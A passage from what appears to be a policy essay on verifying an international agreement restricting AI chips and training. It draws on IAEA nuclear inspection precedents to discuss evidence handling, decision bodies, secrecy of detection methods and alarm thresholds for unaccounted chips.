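On day 0, the agency should withhold some of its evidence, such as the dealer's records or a satellite image, until the accused government has given its first answer in writing, because Iraq repeatedly conceded only what inspectors could already prove. The government must still see the evidence before the vote so that it can point out mistakes.

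The government faces no penalty for the faulty chips or the university store. South Africa's corrections show why an agreement needs a right to correct declarations. A government could abuse that right by waiting until someone asks, as Iran's corrections show. Corrections that a government volunteers could be free of consequences, while corrections made only after someone asks would require independent evidence and lead to more random checks.

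Military buildings should not be exempt from inspection. In March 1993 the IAEA offered North Korea arrangements to minimise its security concerns, provided they did not make the inspection less effective. At the printing works, the government could cover screens and unrelated equipment while inspectors counted chips and tested their identities. For code and data, Baker and colleagues propose starting with tests that output only "pass" or "fail", and revealing more only if doubt persists.

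If the government had refused entry, the board could have found a breach for that alone, as long as the agreement counted refusal as a breach. If the printing works had been empty, the 3,000 chips would still be unaccounted for, and the board would have needed a separate finding that the agency could not verify the declaration. The IAEA's Board made both findings about North Korea. The last 100 chips need not delay a decision, since they are about 0.1 per cent of the country's stock.

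### Who decides

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. This keeps the inspectors' measurements separate from the governments' judgement. The draft treaty gives that judgement to a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Both must agree to every challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres, which hold much of the world's AI compute.

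Excluding the accused government from the vote would solve this, though it might mean that neither country would join. A larger council could decide by majority. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, would require 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection, but members can vote according to alliances more than evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the possibility of international search warrants, approved by a judge accepted by the host country. Whoever decides, a government should not be able to suspend the deadline by disputing the request. North Korea's agreement let the Board demand urgent action even during a formal dispute.

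### Whether to publish detection methods

North Korea might have refused the swipe samples if it had known what they could reveal. Keeping test methods secret could matter even more for computing, because a programmer who knows a test can write software to defeat it.

The argument for publishing a test's method is that a secret test convinces only people who already trust the agency. Outside experts can't check it for flaws, and an accused government can dismiss the result as fabricated. Swipe sampling worked at Kalaye Electric even though Iran had years to learn about the method. But the uranium there was already on the walls, while an operator can prepare for a known software test before the computation starts.

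Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details for experts to examine and keeping others confidential. One way to divide them is by use. The agency could keep secret its inspection plans, the leads it is following, and any test it uses to decide where to look. But it should base a finding of breach only on methods whose workings and error rates the accused government's experts can examine. The agency might therefore have to disclose a useful secret to win a case, and it would sometimes drop the case to protect the secret.

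### Where to set the alarm

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more cheating but also raises more false alarms about honest governments. Suppose 40 honest countries each close one chip balance a year. As in the earlier example, each should have about 100,000 chips, with a standard error of 3,360. The last column shows the chance that the agency would detect another country of that size hiding 7,000 chips.

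| Alarm threshold, standard errors | False alarms | Chance of noticing 7,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 a year | 86% |
| 2 | about 1 a year | 53% |
| 3 | 1 in 18 years | 18% |

The right threshold depends on what the alarm sets off. Let p be the probability that a government is cheating, F the harm of acting against an honest one, and M the harm of failing to act against a cheat. Acting is better if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

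p > F / (F + M)

Suppose M is 100, and F is 1 for a question, 10 for an inspection and 100 for a finding of breach. The agency should then ask a question if p is above 1 per cent, inspect above 9 per cent and support a finding only above 50 per cent. These values are invented, and governments would disagree about the right ones. A government that expects secret AI training to cause a catastrophe would set M far higher, while one that remembers that disbelief of Iraq's denial helped lead to a war would raise F.

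Baker compares this approach to screening many people for a disease with a cheap test, then giving a more precise test to those it flags. Baker warns that frequent false alarms could lead governments to stop taking alarms seriously. Even harmless questions can become a burden, as Iraq complained, so an agreement could limit how many rounds of questions the agency may hold before it closes a case or asks for an inspection.

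Better records would help more than any choice of threshold. If manufacturers' serial numbers cut the error to 0.5 per cent, an alarm set at three standard errors would go off at 1,680 missing chips. It would almost never go off for an honest country and would almost always go off if 7,000 chips were missing. A government that knew the threshold could still hide 1,000 chips, but if the agency kept the threshold secret, governments could suspect the agency of treating them unequally.

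### Would powerful states accept it?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five nuclear-weapon states to accept the inspections it requires of its other members, and Iraq accepted inspection "anywhere" only after losing a war. An AI agreement would need such access in the United States and China. According to the commentary on the draft treaty, the political will for this does not yet exist.

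Baker's 2023 comparison is more hopeful, concluding that, with preparation, governments could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules to ones already managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation would include ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and a limited initial system that governments could expand later, since every strong nuclear system had followed a weaker one. In the talks that led to the SALT I agreements of 1972, the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union let American monitors live beside a missile factory and check what came out.

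The missile treaties are only a partial precedent, because their inspectors visited declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other intelligence. Data centres also hold the work of private companies and their customers. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a closer precedent, since it covers chemicals with civilian uses and allows challenge inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on it for AI but cautions that all such analogies have significant limits.

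Scher and Thiergart note that keeping AI chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, would mean fewer governments have to agree. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing verification methods through export controls before a wider agreement depends on them. It rates on-site inspections as established but invasive, and location checks based on signal delay as new but not invasive. A foreign buyer might accept either in return for American chips. The United States already has the chips, so the main thing an agreement could offer it in return for opening its own data centres is equal access to China's.
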